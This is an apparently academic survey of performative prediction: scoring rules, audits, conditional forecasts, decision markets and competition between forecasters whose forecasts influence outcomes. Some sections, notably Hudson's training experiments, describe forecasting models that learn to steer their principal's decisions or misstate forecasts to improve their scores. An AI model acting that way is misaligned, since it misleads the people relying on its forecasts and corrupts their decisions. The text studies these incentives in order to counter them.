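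The school that announces its pupils' chance of passing an exam can improve its score by making this trade. Its response function was f(p) = 0.3p + 0.49, and its only correct forecast was 0.7. If it announces 0.71 instead, the pass rate rises to 0.703. Under the Brier score, the divergence worsens the school's score by 0.007², or about 0.00005, but the fall in entropy improves it by about 0.0012. For a small departure from a correct forecast, the penalty is proportional to the square of the departure and the gain is proportional to the departure itself, so the penalty for a small enough departure is much smaller than the gain.

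Under the logarithmic score, g(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the school's best forecast satisfies

0.7p − 0.49 = 0.3p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The best forecast is about 0.795, which leads to a pass rate of about 0.73. The expected loss is 0.597, down from 0.611 for the honest forecast. Entropy falls by 0.026, but a divergence of 0.013 offsets about half of that gain. The forecast is too high by 0.066, compared with 0.105 under the Brier score, where the best forecast was 0.85.

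If people react against a forecast, the error goes in the opposite direction. In the traffic example, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a navigation service paid by the Brier score would report 0.575 instead of the correct 0.6. It would understate the risk in order to send more drivers onto the country road, which would raise the probability of a jam to 0.6125.

### How common the incentive is

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem, and that it can arise even when a forecast's effect is not very strong. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which that probability is the only correct forecast but another forecast scores higher. The function's slope is always below 1, so changing the forecast changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

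The construction begins with the extreme case f(p) = p, where every forecast comes true. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast has a higher expected score than the chosen one. Tilting f very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast remains exactly correct, barely changes the expected scores. The other forecast is now slightly wrong but still scores higher.

They also show that such cases are typical. If a smooth response function f is drawn at random, and neither its value nor its slope at any point is especially likely to equal one particular number, then there is zero probability that a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 also has the highest expected score. A correct forecast could have the highest expected score only where f is flat or where the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, which for the Brier and logarithmic scores happens only at 0.5.

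A zero probability of exact honesty does not determine the size of the error. A forecaster who reports 0.701 instead of 0.7 is dishonest in this sense, but few principals would mind.

### How large the errors can be

The condition for the best forecast also limits its error. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g(p)|/g′(p). That ratio never exceeds 0.5 for the Brier score or about 0.224 for the logarithmic score. (Oesterheld and colleagues treat a yes-or-no forecast as a pair of probabilities and measure distances between pairs, so their figures are larger by a factor of √2.) For the school, L is 0.3, so the limit is 0.15 for the Brier score and 0.067 for the logarithmic score, whose actual error is 0.066.

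When events are rare, a small absolute error can be a large relative one, even under the logarithmic score, which looks like the safer choice. Suppose that a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.5p + 0.01, so that the only correct forecast is 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast with the highest expected score is about 0.003, which makes the true probability about 0.011. The error is less than one percentage point, but the forecast understates the risk almost fourfold. The Brier score does worse, since its best forecast is 0 and the event then happens with probability 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues also found in simulations that the Brier score often favoured forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 for uncertain events. The logarithmic score never does so, because its penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite.

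A principal may also want to know how far the forecast is from the one that would have been correct. If L is below 1, there is only one correct forecast, and the distance to it is at most the error divided by 1 − L. Under the Brier score, the school's forecast was wrong by 0.105 and was 0.15 from the correct one, which is the largest distance possible for that error (0.105/0.7).

As L approaches 1, this limit becomes useless under any proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function whose only fixed point is 0.8. Any forecast above 0.8 leaves the probability at 0.8, and below 0.8 the probability falls with the forecast at a slope of 0.97. If the forecaster reports 0, the true probability is 0.024. The expected Brier loss is also 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 0.8. A principal who checked the forecast against outcomes would find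 it nearly accurate, and would have no sign that the event would have been 80% likely under the honest forecast.

To see how large errors are in less contrived cases, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the position of the fixed point. At every slope up to 0.5, the error reached its theoretical limit for some position of the fixed point. At a slope of 0.25, for example, the error can reach 0.125. If the correct forecast is 0.833, the forecaster scores best by announcing that the event is certain, which makes its true probability 0.875. The largest errors shrink at slopes above 0.5 because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely.

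They then drew 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. In each, the true distribution was an average of five randomly drawn distributions, weighted by the forecast probabilities. Fifty-two runs didn't finish within two minutes, which left 948. The average distance between the best forecast and the distribution it produced was 0.100, and in a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. The distance is about 0.1, for example, if a forecast puts one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. The error correlated more strongly with how far the correct forecast was from giving all outcomes equal probability (0.41) than with how strongly the outcome responded to the forecast (0.31).

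Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors greater than 5–10% are common in this setting. That finding depends heavily on how strong the responses they sampled were, and their reported averages imply a typical L of about 0.56. It therefore applies to a forecaster with a great deal of influence, such as a widely trusted AI system whose forecasts many people act on at once. Few public forecasts are likely to have that much influence. With an L of 0.05, the error for a yes-or-no event can't exceed 0.025 under the Brier score or about 0.011 under the logarithmic score.

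### Scoring rules that keep the forecaster nearly honest

The error is at most L|g(p)|/g′(p), so the principal can shrink it by choosing a rule for which g is always small compared with its slope. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule that has g(p) = e^(Kp), where the principal chooses the constant K. The slope of e^(Kp) is K times the function itself, so g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. If L is 0.3, setting K to 30 keeps the error to at most 0.01.

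| Scoring rule | School's best forecast | True pass rate | Error | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| Logarithmic | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

To use this rule, the principal needs to know only an upper limit on the slope of f. If that limit is wrong and the true slope is 0.9, the error can reach 0.03.

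The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the probability being forecast. With K = 30, misjudging a probability of 2/3 costs the forecaster about 150 times as much as misjudging a probability of 1/2 by the same amount. A misjudgement at 0.9 costs about 26 billion times as much as the same misjudgement at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

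No other rule avoids this problem. To keep the error below ε for every response with slope up to L, g must grow at a rate of roughly L/ε times its current size, so it grows exponentially. (Where g is negative, the same argument applies in the other direction.) Oesterheld and colleagues use this to derive a formal lower limit on how unequal the stakes must be, even among probabilities in a range such as 1/4 to 3/4. The limit is weak for moderate precision. With L = 0.3, it doesn't rule out equal stakes for an error of 0.01, but for an error of 0.001, the largest stakes in that range must be more than 20,000 times the smallest.

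Penalizing forecasts in the loss for straying from some default value would also reduce the forecaster's influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues noted that such penalties bring stable and optimal models closer together. But the scoring rule would no longer be proper, so it would reward misreports even when the forecast had no effect.

With three or more outcomes, exponential rules no longer solve the problem. Consider a hypothetical election with three candidates, A, B and C. B and C are always equally likely to win, but if the forecast puts B ahead of C, some of C's supporters give up and A benefits. A's chance is 0.6 plus 0.2 times B's forecast lead over C. The honest forecast is 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, and its expected Brier loss, summed over the candidates, is 0.56. The lowest expected loss, about 0.545, comes from forecasting about 0.64 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.09 for C,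 which makes the true chances about 0.64 for A and 0.18 each for B and C. The forecaster reports A's chance correctly but invents a gap between B and C, because that gap makes A more likely to win.

With only two outcomes, a forecaster can influence the event only by misstating the event's own probability, so the principal can penalize that misstatement heavily. In the election, however, the forecaster misstates one thing to influence another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster can gain in this way under every proper scoring rule. Forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it whose height at each point is the expected score of that forecast if it is correct. The proof takes a nearly straight stretch of one of the bowl's contour lines and chooses a response function under which moving the forecast along that stretch moves the true distribution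 uphill. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because it increases both the penalty for the misreport and the reward for the better outcome.

When L is small, the principal must accept an error at least proportional to L. But the proven minimum is only about 0.013L, whereas the limit for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82L. The best possible rule could have an error anywhere between these figures, so the theorem rules out near-perfect honesty but doesn't show that large errors are unavoidable.

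### Auditing the forecaster

A principal whose payments for accuracy encourage misreporting could try to punish it directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the model. For instance, a court might subpoena a financial institution's documents to check whether it misreported an important figure. The chance of failing the audit increases with the distance between the forecast and p₀, the event's probability before anyone made a forecast. A forecaster who fails receives a penalty c.

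Chan considers two kinds of influence. In the drift model, the true probability moves from p₀ towards the forecast p, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy goods early. The resulting probability is αp + (1 − α)p₀, where α measures the strength of the influence. The school's response function has this form, with α = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.7. In the reversion model, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. The true probability is then a mixture of 0.5 and p₀. The weight on 0.5 is 4(p − 0.5)², which grows as the forecast nears 0 or 1.

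Under both models, Chan proves that audits can't make forecasts fully honest under a strictly proper scoring rule, however large c is, unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1. The risk of failing the audit is lowest at p₀ and barely rises near it, so a small enough move in the right direction gains more by influencing the outcome than it loses in expected penalties. Larger penalties bring the forecast closer to p₀. If the chance of failing the audit is (p − p₀)², the school's best forecast under the Brier score is 0.85 with no penalty, 0.743 with a penalty of 1 and 0.706 with a penalty of 10.

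Changing the scoring rule does not reliably reduce the remaining error. Chan compared the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores by searching over 500 possible forecasts for the one with the highest reward. Under reversion, the logarithmic score moved the forecast further from p₀ than the others did. Under drift, no score kept the forecast closest to p₀ for every value of p₀. When p₀ was above 0.5, the forecaster overstated the probability under drift and understated it under reversion. A principal who doesn't know how people respond therefore can't correct for the error either.

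The remedy in this model is to pay the forecaster the same positive amount whatever happens, instead of paying for accuracy. The audit is then the only part of the reward that depends on the forecast, so reporting p₀ is best. Chan compares this to a salary combined with a penalty for misconduct.

This works only if the audit can detect departures from p₀, which requires evidence of what p₀ was. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. Chan also assumes that the forecaster already knows p₀. In practice a forecaster has to work to find it, and a fixed payment gives no reason to do so unless the audit can also detect when the forecaster doesn't know p₀.

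Chan's standard of honesty also differs from that of Oesterheld and colleagues. The two standards agree under drift, because p₀ is the fixed point, but not under reversion. If p₀ is 0.8 and the forecaster reports 0.8, the true probability falls to 0.69. The only correct forecast is about 0.73, so a strict audit would enforce 0.8 even though it becomes wrong once people have seen it. Someone planning for the election result needs the correct forecast, not a report of how things stood before publication. Chan acknowledges that it isn't always clear what counts as manipulation.

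### Scoring only the divergence

A principal who wants a correct forecast needs a payment that depends on the forecast's divergence from the true probability but not on the entropy of the outcome. The principal could subtract the entropy from the Brier loss, but Boeken and colleagues point out that calculating the entropy requires knowing the true probability, and a principal who knew it would not need a forecast. They therefore propose estimating the divergence from several outcomes that follow the same forecast.

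Let p be the forecast, n the number of outcomes and p̂ the share of them in which the event happened. Their estimate for the Brier score is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first part alone is too large on average, because the observed share varies by chance around the true probability q = f(p), which adds an average of q(1 − q)/n. The second part has the same average, because the expected value of p̂(1 − p̂) is q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n. Subtracting it therefore leaves, on average, (q − p)², the divergence.

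Without the correction, the forecaster would keep a weakened version of the old incentive, because the expected value of the first part is the divergence plus one nth of the entropy. If the school's payment depended on (p̂ − p)² alone for ten pupils, the school's best forecast would be about 0.712. With the full formula, the expected penalty is (0.49 − 0.7p)², which is zero only at 0.7.

With just two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 or 0, the formula reduces to (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), the product of the forecast's two errors. If the outcomes are independent and each has probability q of being 1, each error averages q − p, so their product averages (q − p)². This average is zero when the forecast is correct and positive when it is too high or too low. The unpredictability of a single outcome doesn't add to it.

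The estimate is right only on average, so an individual value can be negative even though a divergence can't be. For example, if the forecast is 0.7 and the event happens in 8 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.16/9, or about −0.008. Boeken and colleagues stress that neither the sample size nor the variance affects whether the method is proper, which is correct for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. In practice, the noise can be much larger than the incentive. With ten pupils and a correct forecast of 0.7, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.031, nearly three times the expected penalty of 0.011 for announcing 0.85. With 1,000 pupils, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0003.

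Boeken and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate for outcomes that are quantities instead of yes-or-no events, using the energy score, a strictly proper rule based on distances. The principal compares the typical distance between the outcomes and random draws from the forecast with the typical distances among the outcomes and among the draws. If the forecast is correct, the outcomes and the draws come from the same distribution and the difference averages zero.

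The forecaster gains nothing in either version by making the world more predictable, and the principal doesn't need to limit the slope of f or run an audit. When several forecasts would be correct, as with the newspaper predicting a bank run, each has an expected penalty of zero, so the payment gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one over another.

The main restriction is that the principal must observe at least two outcomes under the same forecast. With one outcome, the formula divides by zero. No other formula would work either, because any payment based on a single yes-or-no outcome has an expected value of the form a + bq, where a and b depend only on the forecast, while the divergence (q − p)² contains q². A bank either suffers a run after the newspaper's forecast or does not, and nobody can repeat that week to observe a second outcome. Forecasts of elections, wars and financial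 crises have the same problem, and prominent ones might well change the result.

Having many outcomes is not enough if they share a cause. The school's pupils all sit the same exam, so an unexpectedly hard paper would lower every pupil's chance of passing. The expected product of two errors is then the divergence plus the covariance of the outcomes, which measures how much they vary together. If every pupil passed or failed together, the covariance would equal the entropy, and the principal would in effect be using the ordinary Brier loss again. The school would then gain by making the result more predictable, even with 1,000 pupils.

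## Forecasts that guide a choice between actions

People often ask for a forecast because they have a decision to make. In the pandemic example, no published forecast could be correct because the policy makers' decision on social distancing depended on it. The policy makers could instead have asked how likely a large number of infections would be with distancing, and how likely without it. The answer would be a conditional forecast, which consists of one forecast for each possible action.

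### How conditioning removes the circularity

Boeken and colleagues point out that the correct conditional forecast in this example puts the probability of many infections at 1 without distancing and 0 with it. If policy makers use this forecast to choose the action with the lower probability, they impose distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast for that action comes true.

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example with less extreme numbers. An event has a probability of 0.8 if policy makers do nothing and 0.25 if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5. No plain forecast can be correct in this case either, but a conditional forecast of 0.8 without intervention and 0.25 with it is correct whatever they decide.

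This works because the forecast affects the outcome only by affecting the action. An outcome is forecast-invariant if its distribution, once the action is given, no longer depends on the forecast. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. The response function is then constant for each action, so there is exactly one correct conditional forecast and no need to search for a fixed point.

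Boeken and colleagues give a causal condition that guarantees this. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome must have no hidden common cause. The first requirement fails if people read an alarming forecast and stay at home even though the government has not imposed distancing. The second fails if policy makers also act on hospital figures that the forecaster can't see. They might always impose distancing after a high forecast, but after a low one only when the hospital figures are bad. The infection rate in weeks with distancing would then depend on the forecast, even though the forecast had no direct effect on infections.

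If only the causal structure is known, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Boeken and colleagues prove this by taking any route that bypasses the action and constructing a self-defeating response along it, which leaves no correct forecast. For a particular response, a correct forecast may still exist, as in the traffic example, where 0.6 was correct without any conditioning.

In practice, the forecaster may have to condition on several things at once or describe the actions in more detail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish. A prediction that they won't enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, so the forecast still affects the meal. Forecasting each dish separately would remove that influence but require many more forecasts.

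### The forecast that nobody tests

The forecaster may still have a reason not to report the correct conditional forecast. The principal can take only one action, so they can compare only that action's forecast with an outcome.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In Boeken and colleagues' adaptation of their example, action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 1 with probability 0.25. The principal takes the action with the higher forecast, then rewards the forecaster with the Brier score of that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes action 0 and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for action 0 and the correct 0.25 for action 1, the principal takes action 1 and the expected score rises to about −0.19.

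The gain comes entirely from lower entropy. The forecast for the action taken is correct in both cases, so the divergence is zero, but the entropy is 0.1875 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 0. The misreport also halves the principal's chance of success. Checking the forecaster's record wouldn't reveal the misreport, because only forecasts for the action taken can be compared with outcomes, and those are correct. The logarithmic score also rewards the misreport, rising from −0.69 to −0.56.

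Hudson illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die with probability 0.9 under ordinary care and 0.2 with extra care. If the unit asks for a plain forecast, a forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score, and the unit withholds extra care. If it asks for a conditional forecast and chooses the care with the lower predicted risk, the patients still do not get extra care. A risk of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for a risk of 0.2, so the forecaster does best to report 0.9 for ordinary care and an even higher risk for extra care.

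Forecasters can also mislead a principal to get credit for what they know. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies markets in which experts take turns revising a public conditional forecast. Each expert earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one. Suppose a project manager will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market was already right about B. If the expert raises A's figure to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert earns an average of 0.01 under the Brier score for correcting A's figure. Entropy does not change this payoff because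 it affects both scores equally.

In these examples the forecast for the action taken is correct, but the forecaster may gain by misstating that forecast too. Suppose again that actions 0 and 1 succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and that the principal takes action 1 only if the forecast for action 1 is at least 0.4 and the forecast for action 0 is at most 0.4. A forecaster who reports 0.4 for both gets action 1 taken and expects a score of −0.21, which is better than the −0.25 expected from honest reports.

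### What no scoring rule can guarantee

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can give a single forecaster a strict reason to be correct about that action without also giving a reason to misreport the others. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the scores. The Brier and logarithmic scores are symmetric because a correct forecast of failure scores the same as a correct forecast of success.

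The result depends on symmetry. Suppose the principal adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the action succeeds. If an action succeeds with probability q, a correct forecast for it now has an expected payment of q − q(1 − q), or q². This increases with q, so the forecaster prefers the same action as the principal. In the example, an honest report would earn 0.25 on average and the misreport only about 0.06. But to design such a bonus, the principal must say which outcomes they want and how much they want each one. Hudson regards this as one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe and therefore looks for a symmetric solution.

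Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result that makes no assumption about how the principal chooses. They keep forecast-invariance and score the forecast for the action taken with an ordinary scoring rule under which some outcomes are easier to predict than others. For any such rule, they construct a way of choosing actions that makes a false forecast score better than the honest one, even when comparing only actions the principal might take. In their construction, one slightly wrong forecast leads to the action whose outcome is easier to predict, and every other forecast, including the honest one, leads to the other action. Adding some randomness to the choice doesn't prevent this.

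Few principals would decide in that way, so the theorem is mainly a warning to those who don't control how people will use a forecast. A principal who does control the decision can do better, but if they always take the action that looks best, no scoring rule can give the forecaster a strict incentive to be accurate about the actions the principal rejects.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the principal give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. An action with probability d is scored only a fraction d of the time, but its score is multiplied by 1/d, so its expected contribution is the same as if the principal were certain to take it. The forecaster's total expected payment is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, and the forecaster can't raise it by influencing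 the choice.

Suppose the principal in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The expected scores are as follows.

| Payment | Honest forecast | Action 0 understated as 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, higher forecast always chosen | −0.250 | −0.188 |
| Brier score, higher forecast chosen 90% of the time | −0.244 | −0.203 |
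| Brier score divided by the action's probability | −0.438 | −0.528 |

With randomising alone, the forecaster still gains from the misreport, because the principal seldom tests the false forecast. The weights make the penalty for a failed test ten times as large.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a rule can make honesty strictly best for every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. Two experts might disagree only about an action that the principal will never take. If both report honestly, one of them expects at least as high a payment as the other. The expert with the lower or equal expected payment could copy the other's report and expect the same payment as the other, because the two agree about everything that could happen. Honesty is therefore not strictly best for that expert.

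The principal must sometimes take actions that they believe are bad. For example, the intensive care unit would have to withhold extra care from some patients at random. Making these actions less likely increases the payments, and the most the principal could lose grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. If ordinary payments never exceed 1 and the principal can afford to pay at most 100, each action needs a probability of at least 1%. With eight actions, the principal could then take the best one at most 93% of the time. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this financial risk to a third party, but the principal would still sometimes have to take bad actions.

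Hudson adds that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. When the forecaster is a machine-learning model, rare actions also require a great deal of training data. But the method has worked in simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scoring rules of this kind to train several agents, each with its own information, to choose among actions whose payoffs depended on the circumstances.

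Trying every action also solves the problem of retraining. In the intervention example, retraining would make a plain forecast alternate between 0.8 and 0.25. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of retraining is enough for a conditional forecast if the outcome is forecast-invariant and every action keeps a positive probability. The rate in the data is 0.8 without the intervention and 0.25 with it, whatever the earlier model predicted. If the retrained model is flexible enough and has enough data, it is correct and further retraining doesn't change it.

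Boeken and colleagues also call this model performatively optimal, but they measure its loss by the divergence alone. Under the ordinary Brier loss, a model could lower its performative risk by steering the principal towards more predictable actions. Retraining would not teach it to do this, because retraining treats the data as fixed.

### Paying for results

The principal can also pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer developed in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). The principal states a utility for each outcome after each action, meaning a number for how good it is, and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. The forecaster's payment is proportional to the resulting utility, so both want the same action. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example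 expects a utility of 0.5 from action 0 and 0.25 from action 1.

An honest forecast always gets the highest reward, but so do many false ones. Reporting 0.5 and 0.25 gets the same reward as reporting 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, because all three lead to action 0. The principal learns which action to take but not how likely it is to succeed. That may be enough to choose a treatment, but deciding how many hospital beds to reserve also requires the probability of success.

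Paying for results also requires forecast-invariance. Suppose the school in the earlier example, which announces its pupils' chance of passing, paid its forecaster for each pass. The pass rate was 0.3p + 0.49, where p is the announced chance, so the forecaster would earn the most by announcing that every pupil was certain to pass, and 79% would pass. The payment would still match what the school wants, but the forecast would be false.

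Hudson's main objection is that principals often can't specify their utility. The outcome might also change what they value or prevent them from reporting it honestly, and the decision would then have altered the standard used to reward the forecaster. A symmetric accuracy score doesn't depend on the principal's preferences in this way.

Boeken and colleagues make the forecast more informative by adding a small accuracy score to the utility payment. The principal must know some number Δ that is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. The accuracy score is a strictly proper score, scaled to run from 0 to 1 and then multiplied by Δ. A forecaster who steers the principal to a worse action loses more than Δ in expected utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy, so steering always lowers the expected payment. The forecaster therefore earns the most by leading the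 principal to the best action and reporting the correct probability for it.

In the example, the difference in expected utility is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. A forecaster who reports 0.6 for action 0 instead of 0.5 then loses 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002. If the principal knew only that the difference was more than 0.01, the loss from the same error would be 0.0001, which may be too little to make a forecaster careful. The forecast for action 1 still doesn't matter as long as it stays below the forecast for action 0.

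Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know such a difference when considering a bold action, such as a risky operation. The bonus for success combined with the full Brier score was safe above without this knowledge, because the principal valued only success. But suppose one treatment succeeds half the time at no cost, and another succeeds 90% of the time at a cost worth 0.42. Their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.48. With the full Brier score added, correct forecasts would earn 0.25 for the free treatment and 0.39 for the costly one, so the forecaster would steer the principal to the costly one. With Δ below 0.02, the free treatment would earn the forecaster more.

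### Competition between forecasters

Hudson keeps the accuracy score and adds at least one more forecaster. Each forecaster submits a conditional forecast, and the principal then takes an action. A forecaster's reward is the score of their own forecast for that action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero.

When two forecasters compete to predict the same outcome, the entropy cancels because the outcome's unpredictability lowers both scores equally. Each forecaster's expected reward is then the other's divergence minus their own. Because competition measures each forecaster's error relative to the other's, it needs only one outcome, whereas scoring the divergence directly required at least two under the same forecast. Two forecasters who make the same error therefore both receive zero, as they would if both were correct.

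How the principal combines the forecasts also matters. In Hudson's main version, the principal judges each action only by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. Suppose the two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both report 0.2 for action 0, below the correct 0.5, to steer the principal to action 1. Each receives zero. If Ben instead reports 0.5, the principal takes action 0, and Ben's expected score is −0.25 while Ana's is −0.34, so Ben gains 0.09 and Ana loses 0.09. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts that no forecaster can profitably change alone, so their joint misreport is not an equilibrium.

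Overstating an action's prospects also lowers a forecaster's expected score. If both are honest and Ana then raises her forecast for action 1 to 0.6, the principal takes action 1, but Ana's forecast for it is now worse than Ben's and she expects to lose about 0.12. Hudson proves that honesty is always an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and all the forecasters are correct about it. Hudson also proves that among rules with symmetric scores, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, whatever the principal's preferences.

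A principal who would rather use all the information may find it hard to rely only on the most favourable forecast. With two forecasters, averaging the forecasts also works if the principal's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected-utility theory. With three, averaging can fail. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.55, and all three forecasters report 0 for the better action and 0.55 for the other. Even if one forecaster changed their reports to 1 and 0, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.37, and the principal would still take the worse action. No forecaster can expose the error alone by getting the better action taken, so the false forecasts are an equilibrium.

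Two of the three could expose it by both reporting 0.6 for the better action and 0 for the other, and both would profit at the third's expense. In the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) shows that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can cooperate in this way. If all the forecasters collude, they can't raise their total payment, which is always zero, but they also lose nothing by all telling the same lie. The scores alone wouldn't stop them if they had some other reason to prefer an action and could enforce an agreement among themselves.

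The proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If they know different things, a forecaster can again have the motive from the hiring example. Suppose the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.45. Ana knows both figures, but Ben believes the second is 0.15. If both report what they believe, the principal takes the first action and each forecaster expects zero. If Ana instead reports 0.51 for the second action, the principal takes that action, even though it is worse. Ana then expects to gain about 0.086, because Ben's forecast for it is much further from the truth than hers. Hudson lists the assumption of shared information as a subject for further work, and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model.

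Competition gives only a limited incentive to be right about actions that the principal rejects. If Ana's forecast for one of them is wrong enough, Ben can gain from her error by overstating his own forecast so that the principal takes that action. In the original example, Ben can't gain under the Brier score if Ana forecasts 0 for action 1, because he would have to report more than 0.5 to get it taken, which is further from the true 0.25 than her forecast is. Under the logarithmic score he can, because Ana's expected loss would be infinite if the principal took the action.

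If a principal always took an action on which the forecasters disagreed, the forecasters would have a strict incentive to be correct about every action. But the slightest error in a forecast would then make the choice arbitrary. Choosing at random is more practical. Hudson shows that, with competing forecasters, the random choice can be limited to actions the principal would be willing to take if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for those actions will still be correct. The intensive care unit would not have to take any option it considered unacceptable.

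Forecasters also do not need to describe every action separately. The principal can repeatedly divide the actions into two groups, ask about each group and keep the better one, which reduces 1,000 actions to one in about ten comparisons. Hudson proves that honesty remains an equilibrium strategy during this search, even though each answer affects later questions. The search makes it more feasible to specify actions in enough detail that each action's outcome does not depend on the forecast.

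### Training models to compete

Hudson tested competition in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. The principal had a random utility function and was more likely to take actions with higher predicted utility. Hudson trained the forecasting models with the logarithmic loss and let the training signal pass through the principal's choice, so a model would learn to influence that choice whenever doing so improved its score.

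Models trained this way without competition became the most accurate of all on the actions that the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the principal's utility stopped rising. The worse a model's forecast for an action became, the more the model could gain by steering the principal away from that action, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast.

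Hudson compared this with two kinds of competition. In one, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, it competed against a slightly different forecast, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. Both improved accuracy for the actions taken and across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising and ended higher than without competition.

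The model competes against a frozen copy of itself, and its reward is the difference between their scores. While the two are identical, this difference is zero for every action, so a change that only shifts the principal's choice gains nothing. A change that makes the model's forecast more accurate does raise its reward, because the copy stays the same. Training therefore pushes the model to improve its accuracy rather than to influence the choice.

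In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as blocking the training signal that passed through the principal's choice, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and led to higher accuracy and utility, though its advantage was statistically significant only over blocking the signal, not over competition against an identical copy. Hudson speculates that small differences help because the more accurate forecast gains when the principal takes an action that the other has misjudged.

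The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more competitors or first trained the models on historical data. However, the principal in the main experiments had some chance of choosing any action, whereas the central theorem concerns a principal who always takes the best one. Excluding actions with below-median expected utility gave similar results, but the principal still chose at random among the rest. The competing forecasts also came from the same network and differed only through random noise, so the experiments hardly test what happens when one forecaster has important information that the other lacks.

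## Choosing an output whose score depends on the choice

If a forecast can't affect the outcome, the forecaster can compute the expected score of every possible forecast from one estimate of the outcome's probability. If it can, the forecaster needs a separate probability for each candidate forecast, because each would lead to a different outcome distribution. The scoring rules and competitions described so far give a forecaster reasons to be honest, but they don't provide a way to work out these probabilities or to choose a forecast when several would be correct or none would.

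### Setting an output and learning from it

To compare candidate forecasts, the forecaster must estimate what would happen if it released each one. This is easily confused with what such a forecast usually indicates. When a well-informed analyst forecasts that a bank will fail, the forecast is evidence that the bank is in trouble. But a forecaster learns nothing about the bank by choosing to release the same forecast. Its own output is an intervention, written with do(·) notation.

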